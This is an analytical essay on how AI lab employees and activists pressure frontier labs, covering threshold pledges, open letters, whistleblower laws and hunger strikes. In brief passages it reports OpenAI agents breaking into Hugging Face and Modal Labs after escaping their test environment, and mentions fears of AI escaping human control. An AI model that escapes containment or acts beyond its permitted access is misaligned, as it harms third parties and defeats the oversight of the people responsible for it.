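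Deposits of this kind can change behaviour, although few people volunteer for them. The economists Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman offered smokers in the Philippines a savings account whose balance they would forfeit if they failed a nicotine test six months later. Only 11 per cent accepted, but smokers who were offered the account were about three percentage points more likely to pass the test than those who weren't. A researcher who wants to convince strangers probably needs to risk a substantial sum, since small hand-tying costs did not make threats more credible to Quek's respondents.

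### Three hundred out of a thousand

Many people would leave a lab only if others left too. A threshold pledge takes effect only once enough other people have made the same promise.

A lab could have 1,000 employees who would each quit if 300 people did so together, and still have nobody leave. Anyone who quits alone loses her job, and the lab replaces her. Each employee sees nobody leaving, concludes that she would be alone, and stays.

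Suppose someone circulates a pledge that reads, "I will resign on 1 March if at least 300 of us have signed by 1 February." Nobody has to resign unless 300 people sign by the deadline. Anyone who does resign will therefore do so with at least 299 others, provided they keep their word, so the fear of acting alone is no longer a reason not to sign.

But this works only if people still want to leave when 300 others will leave whether or not they do. Suppose resigning costs each person $100,000. A walkout of at least 300 people would slow the lab down, which is worth $250,000 to each person, and a smaller one would achieve nothing.

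| Number of others who resign | Her result if she resigns | Her result if she stays |
|---|---|---|
| None | Loses $100,000 | No change |
| Exactly 299 | Gains $150,000 | No change |
| 300 or more | Gains $150,000 | Gains $250,000 |

If exactly 299 others sign, her signature brings about the walkout, and she gains $150,000 by signing. If 300 or more others sign, she would get the same slowdown without giving up her job, so signing loses her $100,000. Signing is therefore worth it only if, when at least 299 others sign, there is more than a 40 per cent chance that her signature is the deciding one. In a large group the chance is far smaller. If each of the other 999 people has a 30 per cent chance of signing, it is about 5 per cent. The others have the same reason to leave signing to someone else, so the count stalls.

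The temptation to stay returns on 1 March. If 350 people have signed, any one of them can stay at work without making the walkout fail, but it fails if more than 50 do. So the pledge needs a penalty, as an individual's does, and shame may be enough. If staying while her friends left would feel as bad to a signer as losing $120,000, she would gain only $130,000 by staying and would rather leave. Threshold pledges are therefore more promising in a close team than among strangers.

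Raising the threshold to 1,000 would make every signature necessary, but then a single refusal would defeat the plan, and the lab could get that refusal by giving one person a large pay rise.

Real employees would also have different thresholds. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 that a small change in thresholds can determine whether a whole group acts. In a crowd of 100 people, one at each threshold from 0 to 99, one person starts a riot, a second joins him, and eventually everyone is rioting. If the person who needed one companion needs two instead, nobody joins the first rioter.

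A pledge could allow for this by letting each person set her own threshold. Suppose 100 employees would leave if the total reached 100, another 150 if it reached 250, and another 200 if it reached 500. A single threshold of 300 would fail, because only 250 people would accept it. With individual thresholds, those 250 would leave together.

### A draft for the labs

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal on an online forum, applies the idea to lab researchers. Signers would promise to stop work on advancing AI models for at least K months if at least N employees of each frontier lab signed. The author left both numbers open and offered the plan to anyone who wanted to run it. The proposal drew partly on an agreement among synthetic biologists to stop work on mirror life, organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary living things.

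A signer could walk away without resigning, by taking unpaid leave or by coming to work and doing only safety research. She might still lose her job, and an employee on an H-1B visa would then have 60 days to find a new sponsor. The same promise would therefore expose colleagues to very different losses.

The organisers would keep signers' names secret until the trigger occurred and publish only the number at each lab, with the labs' names disguised. The proposal argues that even these totals would impress governments more than an open letter, because they would show how many researchers were willing to make a sacrifice. This overstates what the totals would show, because until the trigger occurs, an anonymous signer who can withdraw has given up no more than someone who signs a statement.

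Secrecy protects signers from their managers, but it also means that nobody will know if they withdraw. A nervous signer could see from the published totals when the threshold was near. The organisers could prevent last-minute withdrawals by requiring 60 days' notice, and announce the names when the threshold was reached. Signers who stayed in their jobs would then face public embarrassment just when they had to act.

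The requirement for N signatures at every lab is probably harder to fix. The author's list includes the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek, whose staff might face scrutiny from their government as well as their employer, and a shortfall at either would release everyone else from the pledge. But if the weaker labs were dropped from the list, they could overtake the leaders during a year-long walkout. One reader estimated that the labs he trusted least were only two to five months behind.

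### OpenAI's staff threaten to leave

The most successful threat by lab employees to quit was over Sam Altman's dismissal, not fear of superintelligence. OpenAI's board dismissed him on 17 November 2023. Staff then wrote to the directors, threatening to follow him to Microsoft, which was setting up an AI subsidiary for him, unless the board resigned and reinstated him.

More than 500 of about 770 employees had signed the threat to quit when Fox Business published *OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns*. By the end of Monday, 747 had signed, or 97 per cent, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). One of them was Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who as a director had helped to remove Altman. The board held out at first, but Altman was back as chief executive within five days.

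The letter was more loosely drafted than the strong pledge. Its trigger was clear enough, but signers said only that they "may choose to resign", and those who stayed would have faced no penalty. The board still had good reason to believe them. Maginative's *OpenAI Employees Revolt, Demanding Board Resignation and Altman Reinstatement* reports that three senior researchers had already quit on the Friday, and SBS's *OpenAI is in crisis* quotes the letter's statement that Microsoft had "positions for all OpenAI employees".

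Those jobs meant that employees took little risk by leaving. Staying might well have been worse, because they had been expecting to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the company would have been worth little without its leaders or most of its staff. Hardly anyone had a reason to stay while the others left, so the temptation that undermines a threshold pledge was largely absent.

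A pledge can therefore bind without a penalty if people would rather keep it than break it when the time comes. Microsoft's offer made it easier to believe that the letter's signers would leave, but harder to tell how much they cared about the cause, since someone with lukewarm feelings about Altman could sign too. If a donor promised a salary to anyone who left a frontier lab over safety, managers would likewise take threats to quit more seriously, but outsiders would learn less about each person's conviction.

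### A march that needs 100,000 people

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, have a pledge on the book's website that is open to the general public. Signers promise to march in Washington for an international treaty banning superintelligence, but only if 100,000 people sign. On the pledge page, *March to Stop Superintelligence*, the organisers explain that large marches can be powerful while small ones "can send the wrong message". They would normally give at least a month's notice of the march. If they don't reach the target, they will work on other strategies.

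By 31 May 2026, 1,056 people had promised to march, about 1 per cent of the target. Another 1,896 had asked for updates without making the promise. The *Statement on Superintelligence* has attracted nearly 70 times as many names, although it had far more publicity and signing it requires less.

The threshold deals well with the fear of marching in a small crowd. MIRI tells prospective marchers that they "can be sure your presence will count". They can be sure of a big crowd if everyone keeps the promise, but nobody would notice if one of the 100,000 stayed at home. People who have to book a flight at a month's notice may well stay at home. A refundable deposit of $50 would make the list of pledges a better forecast of turnout, though fewer people would sign up.

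The high target also makes the promise easy to give. Someone who thinks there is a 2 per cent chance of reaching 100,000 is accepting an expected cost of one-fiftieth of a trip to Washington. A pledge with a target of 10,000 would be a more serious commitment, because it would be more likely to take effect. A march of that size could also build momentum, as Greta Thunberg's school strike did after she began it alone outside the Swedish parliament. But some people who would cross the country to join 100,000 marchers might not do so for 10,000.

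### Companies that promise to pause

Anthropic once made its own version of the pledge that campaigners now want from the whole industry. It promised in its safety policy to halt development of its models if it couldn't control their risks, whatever other companies did. Anthropic wrote the pledge, judged whether its condition had been met and could amend the text, so the only obvious penalty for abandoning it was damage to the company's reputation. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic removed the promise in February 2026, arguing that pausing alone would help less cautious rivals.

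The change damaged Anthropic's reputation, and critics have held it against the company ever since, but the damage evidently didn't stop investors from buying more than $81 billion of its shares nine months later. Withdrawing a promise openly is still better than breaking it in secret, because employees and officials who had relied on it at least learn that it no longer holds.

Anthropic's argument applies only to a company that pauses alone. The central demand of Stop the AI Race, the campaign Michaël Trazzi founded after his fast outside Google DeepMind, is a joint pause. It asks the head of every major lab to commit publicly to pausing frontier development "if every other major lab in the world credibly does the same" (quoted in Financial Express, 2026). The writer Robin Sloan joined a march because of this demand, which he called elegant in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*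 (2026). He said he wouldn't have turned out for a vaguer protest against AI.

Few others have turned out either. Nearly 200 people marched past the San Francisco offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI on 21 March 2026, according to Futurism, and Trazzi called it the biggest AI safety protest in American history. Financial Express put the crowd on 11 July at about 400, while Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices* put it at just over 200. About 150 gathered outside OpenAI on 14 November, after break-ins by AI agents that summer and resignations that autumn, although the campaign had also announced rallies in about 20 cities around the world (enikos.gr's *«Stop The AI Race»*).

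### What the leaders have said

Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, gave the campaign its best answer at Davos in January 2026. Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked whether he would advocate a pause if every other big AI company were willing to join, and he replied, "I think so." He added that a pause would be no use unless the whole world agreed on some minimum standards, and that international cooperation was "a little bit tricky at the moment". *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) quotes at length from the newsletter of the journalist Robert Wright, who thought this "a pretty easy thing to say", since nobody expected the other companies to agree soon.

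Wright is right that Hassabis gave up little by answering as he did. By the formula for an insincere pledge, a promise with a very unlikely trigger has a very small expected cost. He also agreed only to advocate a pause, and didn't say that DeepMind would stop. His answer is still useful because it makes it harder for him to oppose a joint pause if one becomes possible.

Stop The AI Race presents two other statements as partial commitments. Dario Amodei said at Davos that he would "figure something out" if he and Hassabis were the only ones in the race, without naming an act or a date. The campaign also cites OpenAI's charter as a promise to stop competing if another lab is closer to human-level AI. But the charter applies only if the other project is "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious", and it leaves the details to case-by-case agreements. The charter's typical trigger is a better-than-even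 chance that the other project will succeed within two years, but OpenAI would judge both that chance and whether the project meets the conditions. Trazzi accepts that a chief executive who says what he expects to do has not committed to doing it.

Even if every leader made the commitment, the words "does the same" would need to be more precise. They could mean that each lab will pause once the others have paused, in which case all of them could wait for ever. If they instead mean that each lab will pause once the others have made the same pledge, all the pledges take effect when the last leader signs. The second reading works, but it needs a starting date, a definition of a pause and someone to check that the labs have stopped.

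How much checking a pledge needs depends on what each lab would do once the others had stopped. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the labs as being in a situation where each side does better by carrying on, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both stopped. If that is right, each company has an incentive to sign the pledge and train its next model in secret. But if each lab would prefer to stop once its rivals had, the main task is to reassure them that nobody is cheating. Altman told staff in September that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside rivals, according to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). If he meant it, OpenAI fits the second case, but an executive who planned to cheat would say the same thing.

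The labs can't make a pledge binding with promises alone. Fortune (2026) reported that lab employees asked in July for tools that could confirm a slowdown was happening and hold every company to the same rules at once. The companies also fear that competition law might forbid them to agree on a slowdown among themselves, so they may need a government's permission even if they trust one another.

China is the largest gap. SFist's *A 'Stop the AI Race' Rally and Protest Planned Saturday* (2026) objected that the demand required every Chinese company to agree, which seemed impossible. The campaign's November rally called on Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, who were about to meet in Shenzhen, to negotiate a treaty banning superintelligence. A treaty would be harder to win than a chief executive's promise, but governments could inspect the labs and punish cheating, which the companies can't easily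 do to one another.

A smaller pledge from September 2026 is easier to check. Amodei proposed that labs let outside evaluators work inside them, and committed Anthropic to doing so whether or not others did. The Indian news agency ANI reported that Altman promised OpenAI would match the commitment. The condition for his pledge had therefore already been met, and the evaluators could tell whether OpenAI had let them in and shown them what they needed. The pledge doesn't slow anyone down, and a promise to match a rival requires only as much as the rival does. But evaluators with good access could later act as the judges that a joint pause would require.

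### Employees' own conditions

Few lab employees, if any, seem to have published the conditions under which they would quit, so there is no useful record of what such people do when their conditions are met. The nearest historical case is Joseph Rotblat, who left Los Alamos as if he had such a condition, although he hadn't announced one in advance.

Jacob Coxon left Anthropic mostly because of how he felt, not because of a trigger he had set for himself. "It was mostly a gradual emotional thing and eventually it kind of snapped", he told an interviewer, in remarks that The Irish Times reprinted. Someone who relies on her feelings may leave at the right time, but she may also get used to each new risk and never leave. If she wrote down a condition for leaving while she was calm, she could later check events against it.

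Publishing the pledge is riskier. Her managers might move her away from sensitive work, or deliberately stop just short of the line she had drawn. She might also come to think she had drawn the line in the wrong place. She could avoid some of these problems by giving the pledge to a trusted friend, who would ask her about it if the event occurred. That would help her keep her word, but the public would learn nothing from it.

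Publishing as a group could be safer. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff two days after Coxon resigned. It aims to help workers jointly "hold a company to its safety commitments", and Mishkin urged people who weren't resigning to think about the leverage they kept by staying. A shared list of conditions, signed by people on many teams, would be one way to use that leverage, because managers would find it harder to isolate one person or dismiss her worries as a private grievance.

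Senior staff could do more on their own. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September 2026 that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He could turn that warning into a pledge by saying how much longer he would accept scaling at that speed and what he would do afterwards. His colleagues would have some reason to believe him, because he was one of the three researchers who quit the day the board dismissed Altman.

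## What do AI employees risk by signing a letter, and what have letters won?

An AI employee who doesn't want to resign, or promise to resign, can join her colleagues in signing an open letter. Signing is as easy for her as for someone outside the industry, but her managers can read the list, so her risk depends on how they react. In June 2024, lab staff published a letter criticising their industry, and every current OpenAI employee who signed it withheld their name. Anthropic's chief executive himself signed another letter that lab staff published in July 2026.

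### What a signature puts at risk

An employee who angers her managers by signing a letter can lose her job and her unvested shares. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements also put vested shares at risk. A company can sue a signer who reveals trade secrets or breaks a non-disparagement agreement, but it has little basis for suing someone who has made no such agreement and only states an opinion. Damage to a career is harder to prove, because a manager can pass her over for promotion without explaining why. She also has few other places to do the same work, since only a handful of other companies train frontier models.

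Suppose an engineer has $1 million in unvested shares and thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that signing a letter will lose her the job before they vest. Her expected loss from signing is $20,000, while a professor who signs loses nothing. Of 50 engineers like her, probably one will lose $1 million and the rest nothing, but all 50 deserve the same credit because they took the same risk. If their chief executive signs first, that risk may almost disappear, and signing would then cost them about as little as it costs the professor.

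Employees worry that speaking out could hurt their careers. In October 2025 Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, publicly criticised the company for sending subpoenas to nonprofit groups that had opposed it. He wrote that he was speaking "at what is possibly a risk to my whole career", but he stayed at the company.

### Thirteen signers

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, 11 of them from OpenAI, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They warned that AI could entrench inequality, spread misinformation or escape human control, possibly causing human extinction, but they didn't ask for a pause or a ban. They objected that the labs knew far more than outsiders about what their models could do and how well the safeguards worked, yet had only weak obligations to tell governments and none to tell the public.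 Employees could have shared this information, but confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns to anyone except the companies.

The signers asked the labs to accept four principles:

1. A company won't make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risk, or punish critics by interfering with money or shares they have already earned.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to raise concerns with its board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
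3. It will support open criticism and let staff take their concerns to the public as well as to those three bodies, provided they protect trade secrets.
4. It won't retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The fourth is the boldest, because it would let an employee publish company secrets and keep her job. A lab might object that she would decide for herself whether the other channels had failed, and that rivals could profit from what she revealed. The signers partly anticipated this by accepting that staff should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily, and should first use an adequate anonymous process once one existed. A lab that feared public disclosures could therefore make them less likely by setting up such a process.

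Seven people signed the letter openly, and six of them had already left the company they were criticising. Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler had worked at OpenAI, and Ramana Kumar at Google DeepMind. The seventh, Neel Nanda, still worked at DeepMind. Four current and two former OpenAI employees signed anonymously. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter, which brought it attention that most of the signers couldn't have attracted alone.

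The former OpenAI employees risked less by signing the letter in June than they would have in April, because OpenAI had withdrawn its threat to former employees' shares less than two weeks before the letter appeared. Hilton wrote in May that he had signed a non-disparagement agreement when he left a year earlier, solely to keep his vested shares. Kokotajlo refused to sign such an agreement in April, while the threat still stood, so his refusal is better evidence of his sincerity than his signature on the June letter.

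The four current OpenAI employees had no such relief, since their managers could still dismiss them. Nanda could have lost his job too, but he probably risked less than an OpenAI employee would have by signing openly. He said at the time that he had nothing to warn about at DeepMind and signed because he thought staff at every lab should have the right to speak. He was still leading a research team there more than a year later.

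### Signing without a name

Four of the five current employees withheld their names, compared with two of the eight former employees. This is what one would expect if people feared for their jobs. But the numbers are tiny, and OpenAI might not have done what the signers feared.

Anonymity makes signing much less risky. If the engineer with $1 million in unvested shares signs anonymously, she might still be dismissed if an organiser leaks her name or a colleague guesses it. Suppose anonymity cuts her chance of dismissal from 2 per cent to 0.1 per cent. Her expected loss falls from $20,000 to $1,000, which by itself makes her signature weaker evidence that she means what she signed.

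But anonymity also takes away a reward. The insincere researcher in the earlier example valued public attention at $100,000. An anonymous signature brings him none, so he has no reason to accept even a $1,000 risk. Someone with a grudge can still use an anonymous letter to hurt the company, but anonymous signatures are better evidence of sincerity than their low risk suggests.

Anonymous signatures are worse evidence than named ones that the warning is true. A reader who sees "Anonymous, currently OpenAI" can't find out whether the signer tests dangerous models or works in recruiting, and has to trust the organisers that the signer exists. Seven people signed *A Right to Warn* by name and staked their reputations on the list, which is some reassurance. A longer list with no named signers would need a journalist or another trusted outsider to check it.

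An anonymous signer also can't easily answer questions. When Saunders testified before a Senate subcommittee in September 2024 about what he had seen at OpenAI, senators could ask how he knew and consider his old job when judging his answers. None of the four anonymous current employees could have testified this way without giving up their anonymity.

### Dangers that break no law

American companies can usually dismiss staff for any reason the law doesn't forbid. Whistleblower laws forbid some dismissals, but the signers of *A Right to Warn* complained that these laws deal with illegal acts, while many of the dangers that worried them were not yet regulated. Training a model that might one day escape control is legal in most circumstances, so an employee who reports it may have no violation to cite.

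*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that the United States has no single whistleblower law. One federal law protects people who disclose a "substantial and specific" danger to the public, but it covers only government employees. Laws for private companies mostly deal with particular kinds of wrongdoing. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, for example, after the accounting fraud at the energy company Enron. Most states protect only reports of broken laws, although New York goes further.

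Sayidali and colleagues use the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face to show the gap in legal protection. Suppose an OpenAI engineer had noticed a few days earlier that the company's agents might escape from their test environment. If she had warned a government body then, it is unclear whether the law would have protected her, because no break-in had happened yet. After the attack, she could have argued that she was reporting an illegal break-in, but her warning would have come too late to be useful.

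California has since protected some of these warnings, and a bill in Congress would protect more of them.

| | California's SB 53 | Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Introduced in May 2025, not yet law |
| Who can use it | Employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees and contractors of AI companies |
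| Danger they can report | A catastrophe that could kill or injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage | A "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security |
| Whom they can tell | The state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company | Congress, federal agencies and their own supervisor |

SB 53's narrow definition of an employee matters as much as its high threshold. Evan Hubinger, who looks for flaws in Anthropic's safety methods, would probably qualify, but Jacob Coxon probably wouldn't have, because he worked on pretraining. Both laws also protect reports of certain violations.

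Neither measure would do much for someone who signs an open letter, because both protect warnings to officials or to people inside the company. Two older rules might help her. Federal labour law protects non-managers who act together over their working conditions, and California forbids employers from controlling their staff's political activity. A court might apply one of these rules to a letter about superintelligence, but she couldn't count on it. Signing anonymously would make retaliation harder to prove, because she would normally have to show that her employer knew what she had done.

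Anthropic's staff gained some protection when the company listed its shares in November 2026, because the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies who report fraud against shareholders. An engineer who knew that Anthropic had misled investors about a safety test could now rely on the Act if she reported it. But she would struggle to argue that the company had hidden the general danger of AI, because its prospectus describes that danger at length.

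### What changed after *A Right to Warn*

OpenAI answered the letter by pointing to things it had already done. The Decoder reported that the company had an anonymous hotline for staff and had formed a Safety and Security Committee, which included Sam Altman. VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety, call for right to warn* dates the committee to the week before the letter. OpenAI had also largely met the first principle in May, when it changed its exit agreements. The letter can't have caused these changes, although it may have made them harder to reverse.

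Members of Congress wrote to Altman three times that summer. On 22 July, Brian Schatz of Hawaii and four other senators asked about OpenAI's safety commitments and its non-disparagement agreements. Chuck Grassley of Iowa asked on 1 August for records of the agreements staff had to sign. A week later Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts and Lori Trahan, a member of the House, asked how the company treated whistleblowers. Altman replied publicly on 1 August that OpenAI had cancelled the disputed terms in May, so the senators learned little that newspapers hadn't already reported.

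The letter was only one possible reason for these questions. Kelsey Piper had reported on the exit agreements before the letter appeared. In July, OpenAI whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of financial markets, that their agreements illegally discouraged them from contacting regulators. Grassley was responding directly to that complaint.

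Senator Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* on 15 May 2025. The Senate's text lists Schatz, two other Democrats and two Republicans besides Grassley as sponsors. In *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, his office justified the bill by saying that severance and nondisclosure agreements deterred AI staff from talking to Congress. Grassley also said that AI whistleblowers had come to him and told him "that things aren't right", according to Whistleblowers Blog's *Senator AI Whistleblower Bill Will Bring Transparency and Accountability*.

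Private conversations with a senator therefore probably did more to produce the bill than the open letter. But the 13 signers had already described the problem that the bill's most important clause addresses. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) explains that an employee could report a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger, even if the company had broken no other law. She would need only a reasonable belief that the company had failed to do so. If the company punished her, she could get her job back and receive twice her lost pay, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*.

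The bill has many supporters but has made little progress. Senator Grassley's office reported in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that twenty-two organisations had urged the chairman of the Senate health and labour committee to back it. The committee had taken no action by June 2026. That month Grassley and his Democratic co-sponsor, Chris Coons, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In late September Grassley tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November.

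The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the new session begins in January 2027. From then, Democrats will control both chambers, with 56 seats to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). A bill with sponsors from both parties could still pass after that change, but someone would have to reintroduce it. The amendment could become law sooner, since Congress was negotiating the final defence bill at the start of December.

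California acted faster, but its senate had already passed SB 1047, an AI safety bill that included whistleblower protections, before the letter *A Right to Warn* appeared. OpenAI opposed the bill. In September 2024, more than 100 current and former employees of frontier labs wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom urging him to sign it, but he vetoed it that month. The bill's author, Scott Wiener, then introduced SB 53, a less demanding bill that initially centered on whistleblower protection. Newsom signed it in September 2025.

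SB 53 also requires the largest developers to give the staff it covers an anonymous internal channel for reporting dangers. This meets part of the second principle, but it doesn't include the independent organisation that the signers wanted. The fourth principle has made the least progress, because neither SB 53 nor the federal bill protects an employee who gives confidential information to the public, even if she has tried every other channel first.

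Congress could also override some of California's protections. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the House's FRONTIER Act would have replaced the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. Trahan, the bill's co-author, has since been rewriting it. Lau and colleagues report that the new version would override only state laws less strict than the federal one. If so, SB 53's protections should be safer than they were in September.

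### Pacing the Frontier

Lab employees published *Pacing the Frontier* on 28 July 2026. It had 1,134 signers on its first day, nearly 90 times as many as *A Right to Warn*. The signers worked at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and several smaller labs. They asked the US government to help build tools that could slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), but they didn't ask for a slowdown to begin.

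Their managers had little reason to object. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported on the day of publication that Dario Amodei had signed. The blogger thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a supportive statement from OpenAI, which said the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future" and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government.

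This approval makes each signature much weaker evidence of the signer's conviction. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of employees are sincere, and that 10 per cent of the sincere and 2 per cent of the insincere would sign a letter their employer disliked. About 83 per cent of signers would then be sincere. If the employer's approval raised those shares to 60 and 50 per cent, as in the earlier example of a statement that carried no risk, only about 55 per cent of signers would be sincere. An ambitious employee might sign to please her bosses, and a colleague who refused might have to explain why. Refusing would also have been conspicuous in 2023, when 97 per cent of OpenAI's staff signed the letter demanding Altman's return.

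People signed under different conditions. Most of the 1,134 people on the first day's list must have decided before the letter was public. Some may have known that executives would join them, but others may have been guessing how their managers would react. The programmer Willison (2026) reported that the total had reached 1,324 by 2 August and noted that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had signed. The nearly 200 people who joined after the launch could see Amodei's name before adding their own.

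Even the early signers probably took only a modest risk. Those at OpenAI were asking for preparations that their chief executive, Altman, could easily accept. A week before the letter appeared, OpenAI had revealed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Axios reported that Altman said the break-in had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. Around the same time, he told a podcast, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development", to give society time to adapt.

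Still, 267 people signed anonymously. They made up 24 per cent of the first day's list, whereas 80 per cent of the current employees who signed *A Right to Warn* were anonymous. The lower share suggests that signing had become safer, although the letters asked for different things and only five current employees signed the earlier one. Some of the anonymous signers may not yet have known what their managers thought. Google and Meta employees also had less reason than Anthropic employees to feel protected by Amodei's signature. Others may have feared online harassment, or a future employer with different views.

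Large numbers make up for some of what each signature loses. Firing five people would have removed every current employee who signed *A Right to Warn*, but fewer than one in 200 of the first signers of *Pacing the Frontier*. A long list also shows staff that people at rival labs share their view, which they would need to know before making a threshold pledge. It also makes it harder for officials to dismiss slowing down as an idea that only outsiders take seriously, since so many of the people building the models wanted the means to do it.

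The letter drew that many signers because they were asking for less than a halt to frontier scaling. Both Amodei, who wants to keep building, and an employee who wants to stop next week can support developing tools for a possible slowdown. Demanding a halt would probably have lost the executives and much of the staff. OpenAI gave up little by endorsing the letter, because it didn't say when, or at what level of danger, it would slow down. Its promise is about as vague as Demis Hassabis's remark that he would favour a joint pause.

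The signers haven't received most of what they asked for. On 29 September the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord with Donald Trump, who had called AI safety warnings a "hoax" earlier that month. Its main commitments, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, are internal controls, oversight teams, external auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings. Auditors might help to confirm a slowdown, but the accord doesn't commit anyone to slowing down.

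The letter may have made it easier for Amodei and Altman to call for a slowdown in September by showing that their staff would support one. But Amodei had signed the letter himself in July, so it is very unlikely to have changed his mind.

Four paying users of AI chatbots then filed a proposed class action accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of breaking competition law by coordinating the slowdown. The lawsuit supported the signers' view that the labs needed the government's help. It may fail, but a lab that wants an excuse not to cooperate can now cite it.

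OpenAI's endorsement also didn't guarantee that its managers would heed warnings from their own staff. On 29 September The New York Times reported that executives had dismissed employees' concerns about weak oversight of model testing in order to keep releases on schedule. Supporting a letter about a future slowdown is much easier for a company than delaying this month's product because an engineer is worried.

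### Letters that employers had reason to dislike

In early 2026, while Anthropic was resisting the Pentagon's demands over military uses of AI, staff at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter. They feared that their own companies would accept the terms Anthropic had rejected. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* quotes their argument that officials were trying to divide the companies, and that the strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand". The signers wanted to create common knowledge across two rival workforces, and they risked annoying managers who wanted the contracts. Both companies still reached agreements with the Pentagon.

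In late 2025, more than 1,000 Amazon employees anonymously signed a letter against the company's hurried adoption of AI. In the *AI Open Letter* from Amazon Employees for Climate Justice (AECJ), they accused Amazon of making them use AI while it prepared for a future in which it could get rid of them more easily. AECJ's members had particular reason to be careful, because in 2020 Amazon dismissed two of the group's leaders, Emily Cunningham and Maren Costa, after they publicly criticised warehouse conditions. The company said they had repeatedly broken internal policies. Officials at the federal labour board found the dismissals to be illegal retaliation, and Amazon settled the case in 2021.

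The clearest recent dismissals over AI have followed disruptive protests. In April 2025 Microsoft dismissed Ibtihal Aboussad, an engineer, after she interrupted its fiftieth anniversary event to protest against the Israeli military's use of its AI. It dismissed four more employees that August after protests that included a sit-in at its president's office. Many more employees had signed a petition over the same contracts and kept their jobs. Signing appears to be much safer than disrupting company events, although nobody has counted how many signers missed a promotion.

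Retaliation against someone who warns her managers privately is harder to establish. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a risky product and raising concerns about children's safety. OpenAI said that her objections had nothing to do with her dismissal and that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Both sides have an interest in their own version, and outsiders can't see the evidence. But an employee who thinks there is even a one in three chance that OpenAI punished her for objecting has good reason not to sign the next letter.

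## What have hunger strikes against AI companies achieved?

People who don't work at an AI lab can't protest by resigning or by signing a letter that might upset their manager, but they can risk their health. Since September 2025, a handful of people have done so by refusing food outside the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Neither company is known to have granted a striker's demand, but the strikes attracted journalists and inspired other people to fast, and one striker went on to found a campaign that organises marches.

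### Three strikes in September 2025

Guido Reichstadter, a 45-year-old activist, set up a folding chair outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters on 1 September 2025. The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* reports that he wanted Anthropic to stop endangering lives by developing AI, and to use its resources to end the global race through international negotiations. He also wanted Dario Amodei, its chief executive, to explain why he thought he had the right to risk other people's lives. On the first day Reichstadter gave a security guard a letter asking Amodei to meet him, and said he would fast until Amodei agreed.

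He ended his hunger strike after 30 days without getting a meeting. *Inside the AI resistance* (Morgan, 2026) reports that Anthropic did not respond to the protest and that Google DeepMind did not respond to a similar one outside its London office.

Michaël Trazzi, a film-maker and former AI researcher, began that second protest a few days after Reichstadter, who had inspired him. He wanted Demis Hassabis, who then ran DeepMind, to say publicly that it would stop developing frontier models if the other major AI companies did too. Trazzi told Dazed that he had looked for a demand that would make the world better and that Hassabis might accept within a couple of weeks. He wrote on X that a close colleague of Hassabis had passed on his letter, but there is no independent confirmation of this.

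Accounts differ on when Trazzi stopped. The San Francisco Standard reported at the time that he announced the end of his fast on 11 September, after he had fainted and two doctors had advised him to stop. He had fasted for about a week. Denys Sheremet, who had joined his protest, continued and fasted for 16 days in all.

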